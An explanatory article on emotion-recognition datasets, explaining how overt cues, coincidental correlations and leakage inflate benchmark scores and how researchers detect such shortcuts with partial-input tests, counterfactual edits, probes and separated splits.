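# Overt and Covert Cues in Emotion-Recognition Datasets: How Shortcuts Inflate Accuracy and How They Are Detected

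## Overt and covert emotion cues, and what a dataset's labels record

Emotion recognition is the task of judging a person's emotion from something that person wrote, said or did. In machine learning, researchers usually collect inputs, such as sentences, photographs, voice recordings or video clips, and choose a list of possible labels, often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Human annotators pick a label for each input, and when they disagree, the final label is usually the majority's choice. A model learns from one part of the collection, the training set, and predicts labels for the rest, the test set. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs for which its prediction matches the label.

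Some datasets use scales instead of a list of emotions. The most common are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. Annotators rate the person on both, and the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs. With either lists or scales, the score measures agreement with human labels. How well it also measures the model's understanding of emotion depends on which features of the input the model used and on what the annotators were recording.

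### Two sentences about Nadia

Suppose a dataset contains these two sentences, and annotators have labelled both of them "sadness":

- Nadia was sad all evening.
- Nadia failed the exam she had spent the summer preparing for.

A program that only searches for words on a list of emotion terms will label the sentence with "sad" in it correctly. It finds no match in the sentence about the exam, which mentions no feeling. A human reader can infer the emotion, knowing that people sit exams to pass them and that a summer of work means Nadia cared about this one.

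The word "sad" is an overt cue, a directly observable signal of emotion in the input. So is a smile in a photograph or a raised voice in a recording. The failed exam is a covert contextual cue, information about the situation from which a reader has to infer an emotion that the input doesn't display or name. These terms come from Yeo and Jaidka (2025), who observe in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* that emotion-recognition datasets typically contain overt cues. They use the terms to distinguish between recognising an emotion, which means identifying it from surface features such as emotion words, and reasoning about an emotion, which means working it out from the situation. Reasoning can also go from an emotion to its cause, as when someone sees a person crying and guesses what happened. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) describe a wider range of such inferences in *Computational Models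 of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, including those that combine several cues and those that go from an emotion to a person's other mental states.

A correct answer on a covert cue does not prove that the model reasoned. "Failed" has negative connotations, and a model could label the exam sentence from that word alone. It would then mislabel a version in which Nadia failed the entrance exam for a school that her parents had chosen and she dreaded, where relief is more likely. Yeo and Jaidka tried to avoid this problem with stories that vary the outcome and its interpretation while using as few emotion words as possible.

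### Felt, perceived and displayed emotion

A person's emotion can mean what they report feeling (felt emotion), what an observer judges them to feel (perceived emotion), or what their face, voice or words show, whether or not they feel it (displayed emotion). In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research on faces has long conflated three corresponding questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers judge the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to the outward appearance alone.

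*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces and emotion, describes two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take for a sign of real joy. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced it. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

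Most of the common datasets label perceived emotion. *VEATIC* (Ren, Ortega and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 earlier collections, most of which rely on a handful of annotators who judge someone else. MELD, a set of television dialogue clips, had three annotators, and EMOTIC, a set of 18,316 photographs, had three to five. One exception is AM-FED, whose labels record what the face displays, in the form of 12 facial muscle movements. Film clips often have no felt emotion to record because the person on screen is an actor playing a part, so the audience's judgement is the only label available.

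Self-reports come closer to felt emotion, but they depend on people noticing what they feel and finding words for it, and some people cannot. A researcher can also assign the emotion by assumption, for example that a spider causes fear. Bodily measurements don't solve the problem either. Barrett and colleagues found that no measure of the body or brain reliably distinguished one emotion category from another; in anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. They conclude that what researchers call "accuracy" is agreement between human judgements. This matters for models because annotators take shortcuts too. If the annotators labelled every smiling winner "happy" because of the smile, a model that does the same will score perfectly, even if some of the winners were only smiling for the crowd.

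### Appraisal: why the same event can produce different emotions

Appraisal theory, one of the main psychological accounts of emotion, holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation, or appraisal, of an event, so the same event can produce different emotions. For example, a man who misses the last train to his sister's wedding will probably be angry if he blames a friend who promised to drive him to the station and forgot. He is more likely to feel regret if he blames himself for dawdling over breakfast.

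Yeo and Jaidka use three of the dimensions along which people appraise events. Goal conduciveness is whether the event helps or obstructs what the person wants, and it separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Fairness and accountability allow finer distinctions. People tend to feel angry when something obstructs their goal, they blame someone else and the situation seems unjust. If they blame themselves instead, they tend to feel something closer to guilt or regret. Psychologists have measured these tendencies in groups of people, and Yeo and Jaidka warn against reading them as fixed or universal rules.

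The theory also describes how observers recognize emotion. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) set out to test the view that an observer first infers how the other person has appraised the situation and only then names the emotion. On this account, an observer interpreting a covert cue works out what happened, what the person wanted, whom the person blamed, and which emotion usually follows. A dataset that records only the emotion can't be used to check whether a correct answer involved these steps.

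### How much people rely on the situation

Faces do not reveal emotions dependably, so the situation can add information. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which measured how often people's faces took on the configuration traditionally associated with an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. On average, it appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Most studies did not report how often the same configurations appear when the emotion is absent, so that rate is largely unknown. Faces match the traditional configurations more when researchers ask people to pose an emotion, so a dataset of posed faces contains more overt cues than everyday life does.

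VEATIC, Ren and colleagues' video dataset, keeps the surroundings in view. It has 124 clips, 104 from Hollywood films and the rest from home videos, documentaries and reality television. The clips were shown without sound, and 192 observers rated one character's valence and arousal from moment to moment by moving a mouse over a grid. The paper opens with a cropped picture of a woman who appears to be in grief. The uncropped picture shows that she is very happy or excited.

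Ren and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings and then tested it with parts of the picture missing. They scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient. For predictions x and human ratings y the coefficient is

2·s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where s_xy is the covariance of the two, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. It equals 1 when predictions and ratings coincide, and it drops when the predictions rise and fall correctly but sit at the wrong level.

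| What the model received | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Surroundings only | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Character only | 0.51 | 0.57 |

A model given only the surroundings predicted the ratings better than one given only the character. The way the data were split weakens this evidence, because the first 70% of each clip's frames were used for training and the last 30% for testing. The same rooms and costumes often reappear seconds later with similar ratings, so a model can improve its score by memorizing the set without inferring anything about the character.

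Experiments on human observers avoid that problem. In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) had one group rate a character who was blurred out, another rate the character without the surroundings, and a third rate the character with everything visible. On still frames, ratings from the surroundings alone correlated 0.74 with the full-view ratings, and ratings from the character alone correlated 0.79. With video, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.85. These are averages over many observers, which smooth out personal disagreements. When each participant did all three versions, the correlations with that person's own full-view ratings fell to 0.48 for the surroundings and 0.55 for the character, so the surroundings were still nearly as informative as the character.

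There is a standard formula for how an observer might combine the two sources. It assumes that a situation affects the face only by way of the emotion. The probability of emotion e, given situation s and face f, is then proportional to

P(e | s) × P(e | f) / P(e)

where P(e) is how common the emotion is in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of people are sad at any given moment, 70% of people at funerals are sad, and 10% of people with a neutral face are sad. For a neutral face at a funeral the formula gives 0.70 × 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.47, for "sad" and 0.30 × 0.90 / 0.85, or about 0.32, for "not sad". Scaled so that they add up to one, these make sadness about 60% likely. The blank face lowers the estimate a little, and the funeral still dominates.

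*Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) compared this formula with people's judgements of 604 pairs, each made up of a written scenario and a photograph of a professional actor responding to it. The situation alone accounted for the judgements as well as the combined formula did, and sometimes better. The face alone was not enough. Faces mattered more for emotions such as happiness, whose expressions people often see in daily life. Because the photographs showed acting, the study describes how people perceive emotion but does not measure how often they are right about what someone feels.

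### Covert cues, hidden emotions and shortcuts

Writers easily confuse covert cues with hidden emotions, because both involve something that is not overt. If a tennis player loses a final and smiles through the prize ceremony, her defeat is a covert contextual cue, and it would remain one if she walked off without any expression. Her disappointment is a hidden emotion because she is deliberately keeping it off her face, perhaps to follow a social convention about how losers behave, which psychologists call a display rule. Some video datasets purposely include cases of hidden emotion, using clips in which a speaker's words, voice and face conflict.

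A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but fails when the dataset's regularities no longer hold, so it can't be identified from a single photograph. If nearly every smiling face in a collection is labeled "happy", a smile detector will score well on that collection but misclassify the losing finalist. Not every overt cue is a shortcut. The word "sad" is good evidence in "Nadia was sad all evening", and a model should use it. The model goes wrong if it also treats the word as decisive in "nobody could have called her sad".

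Context can also be a shortcut. If most photographs of podiums in a dataset are labeled happy, a model can learn to answer "happy" whenever it detects a podium, without reasoning about who won. VEATIC can be used to check for this because, for some clips, observers rated two characters separately in the same footage. A model that bases its answer on the setting will give both characters the same rating, even when one is winning an argument and the other is losing it.

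### Multimodal models on a conventional benchmark in 2026

Multimodal models, which take in images, video and sound as well as text, do fairly well on conventional tests. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups 13 tasks from existing datasets into basic emotion recognition, emotion in conversation, and socially complex material such as humour and sarcasm. In the paper's January 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest average score, 70.5%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 66.5%. Random guessing scores 25.4%.

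Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 69.3% on basic recognition, 62.3% on conversation and 80.0% on the socially complex tasks. Sarcasm detection, one of the socially complex tasks, is a yes-or-no question, so a random guess is right half the time, whereas basic recognition tasks tend to offer more answers. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model finds sarcasm easier to detect than a plain emotion.

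Hu and colleagues kept an item only if the majority verdict of three reviewers matched the original label. This removes mistakes, but it probably also removes clips on which careful viewers disagree, including some whose overt cues are faint or misleading. An average of 70.5% is consistent with a model that follows what happened to the people in each clip, but it might also come from a model that responds mainly to smiles, tone of voice and patterns in the source datasets.

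Another benchmark, *MME-Emotion*, covers eight tasks with more than 6,000 video clips. The best of the 20 models tested reached a recognition score of 39.3%, much lower than the top score on EmoBench-M. The 20 models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a generation older than the leader on EmoBench-M, so some of the gap may reflect progress in the models. The clips, questions and scoring also differ, and the two scores alone don't show how much each difference contributes.

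## How a shortcut raises a test score, and how it is detected

During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. Any feature that predicts the labels can reduce these errors, even if it has nothing to do with emotion. Once the model gets most of the labels right by detecting smiles, few errors remain to correct. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning.

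In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, and nothing in the data indicated that the network should use shape.

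### Why simple features often win

A model's reliance on a feature depends partly on how reliably the feature indicates the label and partly on how easily the model can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these predictivity and availability, and uses artificial datasets that vary each separately. One feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while another agreed only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times stronger in the input. Neural networks relied on the stronger signal more than an ideal classifier would have, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. In image datasets, enlarging the object that carried the less reliable feature was enough to bias networks toward it. In emotion recognition, a broad smile is probably more available than the fact that the person has just lost a tennis final, which a model might have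 to infer from a scoreboard and an opponent holding the trophy.

A model can also ignore a feature that is just as reliable as the one it uses. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with images that combined a handwritten digit and a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the vehicle in the same task.

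Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the pattern by treating learning as compression. A learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost,

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smile rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and a rule about the situation has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. With 1,000 examples the smile rule is cheaper, at 600 bits against 1,100. With 10,000 examples it costs 5,100 bits against 2,000. The switch comes at 2,250 examples.

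Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour was a shortcut and the shape determined the label. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. But more data does not always help. If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the intended feature does, the formula never predicts a switch. In another experiment, networks trained on larger datasets relied less on the digit's shape and more on complicated watermarks that predicted the labels only in the training environments. The theory also needs a measure of simplicity, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition. Marty and colleagues count a rule as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

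### Why a matching test set hides the problem

Researchers usually create a test set by setting aside a random part of the dataset. The test items come from the same cameras, actors and annotators as the training items, so any accidental link between a cue and an emotion label in the training set recurs in the test set. A high score shows that the model's rule works on more data of the same kind, but many different rules could do that, including ones that rely on these accidental links.

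Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, created a coincidence of this kind with JPEG compression, which leaves traces in a photograph that people hardly notice. They assigned a compression setting to each object category and varied the share of images that followed the assignment. As that share rose, the networks scored higher on test images compressed by the same scheme but lower on the original test images. Anyone who looked only at the matching test set would have concluded that the networks were getting better at recognizing objects.

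### How the mix of items sets the score

Overt cues can raise a score even without a coincidence, simply because a dataset contains many of them. If p is the share of test items with an overt cue, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy on items with an overt cue) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on the rest)

In an invented example, model A is right on 95% of the items with an overt cue and 30% of the others, while model B is right on 80% and 65%. If 80% of the items contain an overt cue, A scores 82% and B scores 77%. If only 40% do, A scores 56% and B scores 71%. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. The two models tie when 70% of the items contain an overt cue, so near that point a benchmark designer can change which model wins by collecting slightly more or fewer such items.

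This happens with real benchmarks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied tests in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to find the step that caused the failure. In one test set, 66.3% of the failures came from errors that the benchmark's designers had inserted, and the rest occurred naturally. A simple classifier trained on another model's internal states came first with 62.0%, ahead of the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro with 60.7%. The classifier did better than DeepSeek on inserted errors but much worse on natural ones. If inserted errors had made up less than 63.0% of the set, DeepSeek would have come first.

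Emotion researchers often report unweighted average recall, which takes the share of correct answers within each emotion class and averages over the classes, so that a common emotion doesn't dominate the score. Items with overt cues can still dominate it. If 80% of the items in every class contain an overt cue, those items determine 80% of the score. Reporting accuracy separately for items with and without overt cues would solve this problem, but someone has to mark which items have them.

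### Valid cues, coincidences and leakage

Inflation can have three sources, and they call for different remedies.

- A valid but easy cue is real evidence of the emotion, such as "sad" in "Nadia was sad all evening".
- A coincidental correlation is an accident of how researchers built the dataset. For example, they might have recorded all the angry speech with one microphone.
- Leakage is overlap between training and test data, such as the same speaker or film clip, which lets a model score by recognizing what it has already encountered.

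If the task is to label the emotions in posts on a forum where 80% of posts name the emotion, Model A's 82% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new posts from that forum. The score is misleading only if someone cites it as evidence that the model can reason about situations.

Coincidences and leakage make the score too high even for the task as defined. A model that identifies anger by the microphone used for the recording will fail when angry people are recorded with a different one. A model that recognizes individual speakers will do worse on speakers it wasn't trained on, and studies of speech and brain recordings have measured the drop. What counts as leakage depends on the intended use. Testing on new recordings of speakers from the training data is reasonable for a device that only its owner will speak to.

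Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures for separating valid cues from coincidences. A feature's probability of necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if someone changes the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce the label if someone adds it to an example with a different label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it reverses the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient. "Sad" is similar, since deleting it from the sentence about Nadia removes the evidence, but adding it to "nobody could have called her…" doesn't make the sentence describe a sad person.

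Some researchers hold that every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious in language tasks. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this view with the older causal view, under which a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Under the first, stricter view, even the word "sad" would be a shortcut. The causal view fits emotion recognition better, because people do use the word to report their sadness.

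### Testing with and without a background sound

A direct way to look for a shortcut is to test the same model on data with and without the suspected cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for five sounds in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*. They paired each with a background sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one model on clips in which the target sound always came with the background sound and another on clips without the background sound. They then tested each model on both kinds of clips.

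| Target sound | Trained with background: tested with | Trained with background: tested without | Trained without background: tested with | Trained without background: tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause (laughter) | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird (wind) | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car (male speech) | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid (female speech) | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
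| Dog (clock) | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

Each score is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else, so a model that never predicted "liquid" would get 0.5. The liquid model scored 0.579, which is close to that. It had apparently learned to detect a woman speaking. Four of the five models did significantly worse without the background sound. The dog model did not, which shows that a correlation in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut.

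The two test sets use different recordings for their target clips, so one set might be harder. Models trained without the background sound provide a rough check. For liquid, the model trained without it scored 0.829 on both sets, so clip difficulty is unlikely to explain the 0.27 fall for the model trained with it. For birds, the model trained without it scored 0.08 higher on the windy clips, so those clips may be easier, and perhaps half of the 0.18 fall for the model trained with it is not due to a shortcut. Each test set also has only about 50 target clips.

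This comparison only works if someone already suspects the cue, so Bolaños and colleagues also built a system to find cues automatically. It silences short stretches of a clip to see which parts influence the model's answer, has six audio-language models describe those parts, and keeps descriptions on which at least three agree. It identified laughter as a cue for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquid. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to recognize it as wind.

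### Partial-input tests

In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of every input, train a new model on what remains, and compare its score with that of a model trained on the full inputs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) examined the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on both sentences scored 88.28%, and one trained on only the second still scored 70.10%, although the question makes no sense without the first.

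If a model scores well when given only part of the input, that part predicts the label. A model given the full input may still use the rest, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out. A high score on partial input also doesn't always reveal a flaw in the dataset. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). Some of those answers may come from general knowledge, because training a text-only model on part of the test questions did little to help it answer the others. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, the same training raised a text-only model's score by 17.9 points, which suggests that the wording contains learnable patterns. In emotion recognition, the part of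 the input that predicts the label may be legitimate evidence. Ren and colleagues' model could predict ratings from the surroundings alone, and people can also learn something about emotion from surroundings.

A low score on partial input does not rule out a shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs in which each sentence contained a code word and only the combination of the two code words revealed the label. A model given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding either. Real data had a milder version of the problem. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised the partial-input score from 70.10% to 74.6%.

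Some recent benchmarks do well on this test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, gave GPT-6-astra its 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, mostly by guessing correctly on questions with two possible answers. So the questions alone rarely give away the answers, but the images and videos could still contain a shortcut.

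### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one cue and leaves the rest of the input alone. For example, researchers can put a new background behind the same person in a photograph. Because the two versions differ only in that cue, comparing the model's predictions on them can show whether the model depends on it, which a correlation in the dataset cannot show.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the process for text. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes a small program to check for each one. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in statistical tests. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a different language model checks the rewrites. If the tested model's probability for the associated label falls by more than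 three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model uses the pattern.

In a test of ten patterns from a natural language inference dataset, two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used nine and six of them respectively, though both had trained on the same data. The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or a similar word in one sentence and "never" or a similar word in the other, did not pass the test on either model. With only 27 edited examples available for that pattern, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

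The method found no shortcuts in BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, although words like "excellent" strongly predicted the label. Ravuru and Srivastava regard such words as part of what the task measures. But the rewrites had to keep the review positive, so other words of praise remained or replaced the ones removed. The result shows that the models didn't depend on particular words, but leaves open whether they could classify a review that never states an opinion.

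A drop in accuracy after an edit can have causes other than a shortcut. Deleting "sad" from "Nadia was sad all evening" leaves "Nadia was all evening", and a model might fail on this because it is ungrammatical. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the general problem that removing or replacing a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the result may reflect how the model behaves on nonsense. "Nadia was home all evening" is grammatical, but the edit has removed the real evidence of sadness, and a human reader would no longer answer "sadness" either. A drop is good evidence of a shortcut only if the edited input is natural and people who haven't seen the original still choose the same label.

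Controls can help separate these explanations. In one of Xu and Gao's datasets, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, and models trained on those logs learned to detect where it stopped. When Xu and Gao filled the gap with plausible reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. A classifier that couldn't detect where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points on the same edited logs, so the added text itself explains only about 9 points of the loss. Ravuru and Srivastava also had a person check 100 accepted edits, and the label was still correct in 94.

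### Splits that keep speakers or clips apart

To test for leakage, researchers can put all recordings of a speaker, or all frames of a clip, in either the training set or the test set. If the score is much lower than with a random split, the model was probably benefiting from having seen the same speakers or clips in training. The drop can have other causes, such as test speakers who are unusually hard to read, so it helps to repeat the test with different groups of speakers.

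A separated split removes only the overlap its designers thought of. If the training and test sets have different actors reading the same sentences, a model can still recognize the sentences. The split also leaves coincidental patterns that all the groups share. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Putting different patients in the training and test sets would not have exposed this, because both sets would still have included patients from the same hospitals.

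### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations to find out what information they contain. Stojnić and colleagues found that probes could predict compression settings and camera models from the representations of image-recognition networks. The representations therefore contain this information, but the networks may not use it.

A separate test measured whether the networks used compression when classifying images. The networks classified each test image by comparing it with labelled examples. In one condition, the examples from the correct category had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, the examples from the wrong categories did. A gap in accuracy between the conditions means compression interferes with recognition. This gap was larger and the probe's accuracy was higher in networks trained on a stronger artificial link between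 compression and category. In a later experiment with captioned web photographs, a stronger link between camera settings and topic consistently increased the interference, but the probe results were less clear.

Researchers can also use a probe to predict a model's answers from simple features of the input, such as word counts. If the probe succeeds, those features are enough to reproduce the model's answers on that dataset, though the model may have reached them in another way.

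### Items whose cues conflict

When two cues always agree, you can't tell from a correct answer which one a model used. You can find out by testing the model on items where the cues disagree. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks labelled "elephant". The tennis player who smiles after losing her final would give an emotion dataset a similar test item, provided that the label records the emotion she felt.

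Test items that set the shortcut against the correct answer can also be harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa treats two sentences with many words in common as meaning the same. It was right on 56.2% of one set of sentence pairs that shared their words but did not follow from each other, and on 93.6% of another such set. The harder set contained more unusual grammar, including passive constructions, so some of the errors may have come from the grammar rather than the shared words.

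A model can also score well on conflicting items but do worse on the others. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that always marked the final step as the error, using a set of 168 video-agent logs. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, which by itself would suggest real analysis, but it missed 39 errors that the rule found. Overall, it was 7.1 points less accurate than the rule.

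## Texts that never name the emotion

Emotion words are the most obvious overt cues in a text, so researchers have tried removing them. A 2018 competition did this with almost 200,000 tweets, and its results suggest that systems can often identify the emotion without inferring what happened to anyone. Benchmarks from 2026 use harder texts, including some whose wording conflicts with the feeling behind it. The correct answers for these texts are also harder to determine.

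### The 2018 Implicit Emotion Shared Task

In *IEST*, Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) searched Twitter for 21 emotion words, such as "furious" and "shocked", each followed immediately by "that", "because" or "when". Such tweets probably go on to say what caused the emotion. They discarded tweets containing more than one of the words and replaced the remaining word with a placeholder. Systems had to choose among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In one tweet, the writer's stepmother "got so [blank]" when she came home and found the boys hadn't gone to Austin. Klinger and colleagues think she was probably happy, since the boys were still at home.

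The label was the emotion class of the word the writer had used, so nobody had to annotate the tweets by hand. The dataset had 153,383 tweets for training, 9,591 for trial runs and 28,757 for the test. The official score was macro-F1, which scores each emotion on how many of its tweets the system finds and how many of its guesses are right, then averages the six scores. A baseline that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words scored 59.9%. Thirty teams took part, and the best system scored 71.5%.

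Klinger and colleagues also gave 900 of the tweets to crowd workers, with at least three workers per tweet. The workers scored 45%, while the simple baseline scored 59.9% on the full test set. The gap in accuracy was smaller when both were compared on the same 900 tweets.

| Word after the blank | People | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| that | 41% | 60% |
| when | 49% | 53% |
| because | 51% | 50% |

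The three groups are the same size, so the averages are 47% for people and 54% for the baseline. Nearly all of the baseline's advantage came from tweets with "that".

The baseline had also trained on more than 150,000 labelled tweets, from which it learned how often people on Twitter use each emotion word. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of people complaining about a cancelled flight write "angry", 30% write "disgusted" and 20% write "sad". A system that always answers "anger" would be right 50% of the time, while a reader who guesses each emotion in those proportions would be right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), despite knowing the proportions exactly. The crowd workers' mistakes are consistent with this. When the missing word was "disgusted" or "disgusting", they answered "anger" 31% of the time, "sadness" 25% and "disgust" only 15%.

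### What the remaining words gave away

Some tweets accidentally revealed the answer. The search did not require a space before the emotion word, so "unhappy" became "un" followed by the placeholder, with the label "joy". Every team's system got several of these tweets right, whereas a reader who realized that the writer was unhappy would have been marked wrong. The systems also learned to answer "anger" for "fast and [blank]", a phrase from a film title. Some tweets still contained other emotion words.

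Grammar can also narrow down the missing emotion word. "It's [blank] that" fits "disgusting", "surprising" and "sad" but not "afraid" or "furious", whatever the rest of the tweet is about. This may be why the baseline did well on tweets with "that". Klinger and colleagues suspected that systems were using the small grammatical words next to the blank, and urged researchers to check whether the models had learned to infer emotions from situations.

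The winning system, described in *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018), combined several other models with a language model trained on tweets, which estimated how likely each emotion's words were to fill the blank. A language model can base this estimate on the situation, for example by predicting "happy" in a tweet about a birth, but it can also use grammar and stock phrases, and the score does not show which of these it used. Removing the overt word made the task harder without making reasoning necessary.

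### Texts written without emotion words

A text written without emotion words from the start has no blank that a model could fill in from the surrounding grammar. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) uses short clinical vignettes that convey an emotion through the situation alone, each paired with a neutral version. A classifier trained on GoEmotions, a large collection of online comments, named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. It could still detect that the vignettes were more emotional than the neutral versions.

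*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found a similar split inside six language models. Probes separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones perfectly, but identifying the particular emotion depended partly on emotion words. Perfect separation might not require reasoning about the person, though. In *AIPsy-Affect*, even a simple list of pleasant and unpleasant words detected a difference between the vignettes and their neutral versions, because the words describing the situations differed.

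### CUE-Bench: what speakers express and what they imply

*Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CUE-Bench, a set of 51,823 Chinese texts from conversations, social media, customer service and other sources. Some of these texts do contain strong emotional language, but it may not match what the speaker means. One label records what the wording expresses, and another records what the speaker implies in context. Together, the two labels determine the text's "stance", one of nine.

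| Wording | Implies something positive | Implies nothing either way | Implies something negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Formulaic positive | Sarcastic negative |
| Neutral | Understated positive | Neutral | Veiled negative |
| Negative | Affiliative positive | Reportive negative | Negative |

One example is "Fine, keep following this plan. I won't comment on the result." An annotator first judges the wording by itself, which is neutral, and then what the speaker implies, which is negative because someone who liked the plan would have no reason to withhold comment. The table maps these two judgements to the stance "veiled negative". An annotator who finds that stance implausible has to revise one of the two judgements and can't pick another stance directly.

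The annotator then chooses one of eight communicative purposes, such as politeness, irony or suppressing a feeling, and finally one of 25 emotions. The stance narrows the choice of emotion but doesn't determine it, so the speaker in the example could feel contempt, disappointment or outrage.

Zheng and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, label 60,000 candidate texts and kept the 20,000 on which the models agreed. Human annotators settled 10,000 of the disagreements. For the other 30,000, a language model chose between the two candidate labels twice, with their order reversed the second time. Zheng and colleagues kept only the 21,823 texts for which it chose the same label both times. Apart from small audits, people therefore checked the labels of only about a fifth of the final dataset.

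Zheng and colleagues estimate that 3.1% of the final labels, or about 1,600, are unreliable, which is probably too low. When experts audited 100 of the labels on which the two models had agreed, they rejected 8, which alone suggests about 1,600 errors among those 20,000 texts. The estimate could then be right only if almost none of the 21,823 labels that a language model chose were wrong. In another audit, of 1,500 disagreements, the adjudicating model contradicted itself or the human reviewers on 62% of the veiled negative texts. Veiled negative is the most common stance in the dataset, at 22.3%.

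### How much the correct stance helps

The table shows how often two models chose the correct emotion from 25 options. In the second row, the models had to work out the wording, implied feeling, stance and purpose themselves before naming the emotion. In the last two rows, Zheng and colleagues gave them some of the correct labels.

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
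|---|---|---|
| The text | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| The text and instructions to follow the matrix | 31.3% | 33.9% |
| The text and the correct stance | 39.2% | 43.0% |
| The text, the correct stance and the correct purpose | 43.2% | 48.9% |

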